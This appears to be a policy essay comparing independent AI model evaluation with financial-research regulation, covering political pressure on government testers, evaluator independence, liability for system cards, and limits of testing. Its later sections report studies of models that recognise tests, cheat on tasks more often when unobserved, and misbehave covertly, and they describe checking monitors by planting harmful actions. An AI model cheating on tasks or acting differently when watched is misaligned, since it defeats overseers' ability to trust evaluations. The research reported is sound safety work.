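Government testers have to please politicians. In the United States, the tester is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But a bank's rules on supervising analysts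 are meant to prevent informal reporting lines, which let someone apply pressure without leaving a record.

The White House could push for either lenient or harsh findings. It wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which is a reason to play down a danger, but it can also be hard on individual labs. In June, export controls that Anthropic called excessive led the company to temporarily disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A lab that had quarrelled with the president might reasonably distrust a harsh finding from CAISSI, and customers might distrust a favorable one about a lab he liked.

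Making the agency formally independent may no longer solve this. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the president. That includes the SEC, so a FINRA for AI that reported to it would indirectly have the same weakness.

| | Self-regulatory body | Licensed verifiers | Government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
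| Who pays | Labs, through common fees | Usually the lab under review | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The body | Usually the lab | The government |
| Strongest penalty | Fines or expulsion, if a law backs them | Loss of the evaluator's licence | Blocking a model, if a law allows it |
| Main danger | The biggest labs control it | Evaluators compete to be lenient | Politicians interfere |

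A combination would probably work better than any one of these. Licensed verifiers could do most of the testing, with a common body assigning and paying them, as in Gujarat. Government testers could handle work that needs classified information, such as tests for biological weapons. Any of the three could then contradict the others in public, which would make it harder for a lab or a president to control the result. This would add bureaucracy, and small developers should be exempt from most of it.

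### What can start without a regulator

Many of the safeguards require only a contract. An evaluator and a lab can agree today that pay won't depend on the findings, that the contract will last two years, and that the lab won't see the conclusions in draft. But only the parties can enforce a contract. A small evaluator is unlikely to sue its biggest customer, and people who relied on a misleading report can't sue under a contract they didn't sign.

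| Safeguard | Without a regulator | What a regulator would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contract terms for evaluators | Evaluators can insist on a shared standard such as AEF-1 | It can stop others from undercutting them |
| No sales staff in the drafting | A lab can adopt the rule itself | It can inspect the drafts |
| Signatures by test leads | A lab can adopt the rule itself | It can suspend people who sign falsely |
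| Conflict statements | Labs and evaluators can publish them | It can check them against accounts and contracts |
| No retaliation against testers | A lab can promise it | It can investigate, and penalise the lab |
| Evaluators chosen by someone else | A few willing labs can try it | It can make every lab take part |

The rules in the last two rows, on retaliation and choosing evaluators by lottery, need a regulator most. A lab's promise not to retaliate protects people least when the lab is angry enough to break it, and a lab with something to hide won't volunteer for the lottery. Checking conflict statements is the next most in need of a regulator, since the Deutsche Bank case shows how long a gap that looks honest can last, even under inspection.

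SB 53 can already give some voluntary rules legal force, because it binds large developers to their own safety frameworks. If Northmere wrote into its framework that sales staff may not edit risk findings, breaking that rule could cost it up to $1 million. Northmere could later delete the rule, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer would advise Northmere not to write the rule down at all. Customers could counter that advice by asking for the rule before they buy.

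Record-keeping should begin first, because labs cannot do it retroactively. If Illinois's auditors want to know in 2028 how a lab's assessment of a model changed between the first draft and the published card, the lab will need to have kept its drafts. FINRA's three-year minimum would be a reasonable starting point, and storing a few hundred pages costs almost nothing.

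## Where the comparison fails

FINRA wrote Rule 2241 for analysts who judge other companies' shares, whereas AI labs judge their own models. Outsiders can check an analyst's judgment against daily share prices, but they have no equally convenient way to check a lab's. Differences like these limit what labs can learn from stock research, though other parts of finance sometimes offer a better template.

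### A system card resembles a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. In a system card, a company also describes something it wants to sell, so the card may resemble a prospectus more than an analyst's report. FINRA doesn't count a prospectus as research, and it also excludes the equivalent documents for private share sales unless they are presented as research.

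Nobody expects a company to be impartial about its own shares, so American securities law relies on liability instead of independence. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, investors can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly. An outside accounting firm audits the accounts and can be liable for what it certified.

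In 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its IPO and a system card for Claude Fable 5.2. People who bought shares in the IPO can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement. A business that chose Claude Fable 5.2 because of a false statement in the system card would have to rely on general laws against deception, because only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53.

Liability would suit the factual parts of a card well. An auditor with access to the lab's records could check whether the lab ran a test on the final model. Liability is harder to apply to judgements such as "low risk". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share offering isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it was reached. That would be a sensible standard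 for labs too, but a court would have to find out what the testers believed. Signatures and saved drafts would help it do so.

| Part of the card | Closest finance document | Most useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, dates and model versions | Prospectus | Liability and an outside audit |
| Judgement on a danger threshold | Analyst's report | Barriers, pay rules and signatures |
| A paid evaluator's findings | Issuer-sponsored research | Fair contract terms and disclosure |

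Too much liability could make the cards worse. A lab that feared a lawsuit over any reassuring sentence might list every conceivable danger and stop volunteering unfavorable results.

Audits have also failed badly in finance. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They add that the public often thinks an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

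### Safety claims have no share price

If an analyst rates a share "buy" and it loses half its value, everyone can see the mistake. Rule 2241 relies on this in its requirement for price charts and its rules on analysts' pay. But a lab can be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe for decades without anyone noticing.

Suppose Northmere, the invented lab, puts the chance of its models causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, but the real chance is 2%. The chance of 20 years passing without a catastrophe would be 67%, compared with 98% if Northmere's estimate were right. An outsider would therefore learn very little from 20 such years about which number was correct. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 2% a year, and by then Northmere would have replaced its models many times.

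Share prices are an imperfect test too. A "buy" rating on an internet share looked right for most of 1999, even if the analyst didn't believe it. Regulators built their case against Merrill Lynch mainly on e-mails, and a lab's internal messages could also suggest that its testers didn't believe what they wrote.

A lab can also divide a large claim into smaller ones that outsiders can test. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. An evaluator could test part of the claim about safeguards by planting harmful actions in a model's work and counting how many the company's monitors catch.

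Near misses are also evidence. The aviation industry treats them as early warnings, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Labs should publish the predictions behind their estimates so that outsiders can compare them with later incidents. Even so, one mistaken assumption could undermine several of the smaller claims at once. For example, Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

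### Honest evaluators can still be wrong

Independence removes a reason to mislead people, but it doesn't make anyone good at measuring risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions and five-point scales to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could be fatal.

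Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists scored differently because their priorities differed, not because they were careless. One might put immediate safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person talking. An average of their scores might be a number that none of them agreed with. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but a lab could get quite a different result depending on which of them it chose as its evaluator.

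Automated scoring doesn't solve the problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic methods on the same 2,160 runs by AI agents. The benchmark's own scoring and a language model acting as judge, which testers often treat as interchangeable, gave the same verdict only 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Yet when the judge scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a method can be very consistent and still disagree with another reasonable method.

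Evaluators can choose among several defensible scoring methods, so a gap between the results of paid and unpaid evaluators may come from the method rather than from bias. Testing for bias by comparing the two groups therefore requires both to use the same method. This choice of methods also strengthens the case for conflict rules, because an evaluator who wants more work can pick the most flattering one without lying.

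#### Abilities that tests miss

A model's score also depends on how hard the tester tries. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with better software tools or more computing power may get more out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't explain how testers drew it out is only a claim about one test set-up.

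Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. A model may therefore do better on the benchmark than on messier work. An unexplored ability also isn't necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model is hiding anything.

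Labs have a financial reason to try harder on some tests than on others, because a high coding score helps sell a model, while a high score on a test of biological weapons skills may delay its release. A lab could partly address this by publishing how much time and computing power it spent on each test, and by putting at least as much effort into tests for dangerous skills as into the tests it advertises. Readers could then see an imbalance even if they couldn't judge the methods.

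#### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better in a test than in real use without anyone at the lab asking it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using a collection of 746. Given one of each at random, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

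However, those models were answering a direct question and might not think about it unprompted. The evidence on whether they act differently is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that added one line to a task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) instead looked for signs of suspicion in the written reasoning of models controlling simulated robots.

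| Model | Behaviour | Told of a test, or suspected one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheated on the task | 7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheated on the same task | 53% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Acted unsafely with a robot | 24% | 39% |

The DeepSeek figures don't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. OpenAI and Apollo Research have stronger evidence of cause and effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved covertly more often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that similar changes had at most small effects on some downloadable models' answers. In June, Anthropic reported only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although the model's internal workings largely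 distinguished tests from real use.

Independence alone doesn't solve this problem for an evaluator. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Both are probably right, so evaluators need realistic tests before release and records of real use afterwards. Labs control access to most of those records, which is another reason to set the terms of access in advance.

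### Evaluators need secrets and must keep some of them

Banks try to keep their analysts away from confidential deals. Since 2000, an SEC rule has also generally barred listed companies from giving analysts important news before the public gets it. An AI evaluator, by contrast, needs access to confidential information, because a model's public behaviour may reveal little about its training or safeguards.

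Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe three levels of access:

1. The evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
2. The evaluator can also see some internal data, retrain the model on chosen examples and read more about its development.
3. The evaluator can examine everything, including the model's weights and training data.

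Each step up in access allows a better evaluation but increases the danger of theft, tampering or an accidental leak. The EU code promises evaluators "sufficient access", but neither the code nor the paper defines the term. Google supported the work, and a lab may welcome a long list of reasons to restrict access, but the risks are real. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without the lab's safeguards.

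In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo worried that evaluators who were given a desk at the lab and invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become their friends.

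Some findings are also too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed account of how a model helped someone evade biological screening could help others do the same, a risk that an honest report on a software company's profits doesn't carry. Brundage and colleagues note that even the questions and answers in a biology test can contain hazardous information. The public version of a report could include how often the safeguards failed, such as in 14 of 20 attempts, but leave out how they failed.

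Financial auditors are a better model here than analysts because they see a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the lab's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The finance rules on pay and conflicts matter more under this arrangement, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust someone who has. An evaluator with inside knowledge of a listed lab should also be barred from trading its shares.

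### Too few evaluators for rotation

A regulator might want labs to change evaluators regularly, before the two sides become too comfortable with each other. Regular rotation is easy when hundreds of firms are qualified, but much harder when only three or four can test a model for biological risks.

Suppose six labs share three biology evaluators, so that each evaluator works for two labs. An evaluator must leave a lab after two years and stay away for four. A lab can use the first evaluator in years one and two, the second in years three and four, and the third in years five and six. The first is eligible again in year seven. But if one evaluator closes or a lab rejects one, the affected lab has nobody left to hire in year five. Each evaluator would also get about half its income from each client if it did no other work, far above the 10% or 15% that usually worries auditors.

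Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback, because the person who knows most about how a lab trains its models may have worked there last month. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Few organisations outside the labs could assemble a team like that.

The shortage of auditors may not be permanent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and attract people to the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. They also warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. The White House Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors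 could have that effect.

Until the field grows, regulators could rotate individuals instead of organisations. American accounting rules already require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but allow the firm to stay. An AI evaluator could likewise change the person who signs its findings and keep the staff who know the lab's systems. Rotating individuals wouldn't remove the organisation's financial interest in keeping the client, so it would work best if a common fund paid the fees.

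### The people at risk often aren't the readers

Stock research rules mainly protect investors who might lose money by trusting a report. A system card can mislead customers in much the same way, for example by understating how often a model lies about its code. But if a model helps someone release a virus, most of the victims will never have used the model or read its system card, so they can't protect themselves by discounting a biased one.

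Customers may not protect the public. An investor nearly always wants an accurate rating, but a company buying an AI model may prefer a lenient danger rating because it means fewer restrictions on what the model will do. The lab and its customer could both be happy with a report that leaves everyone else in danger. Pressure from buyers should therefore improve the parts of a report about reliability more than the parts about catastrophes.

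Someone has to read those parts on the public's behalf. A regulator is the obvious choice, and the EU is right to give its regulator more detail than labs publish. Insurers and large public buyers could also help. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, though they acknowledge that not every lab sells to governments.

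Even a regulator with a perfectly honest report needs the power to act on it. Finance has separate rules for harm to outsiders. Banks must keep enough capital to absorb losses, partly because a bank's collapse can hurt people who never dealt with it. Honest research would not replace that requirement. For the most dangerous models, the equivalent would be a limit on the risk a lab may impose on the public, with an independent evaluator checking whether the lab stays below it.
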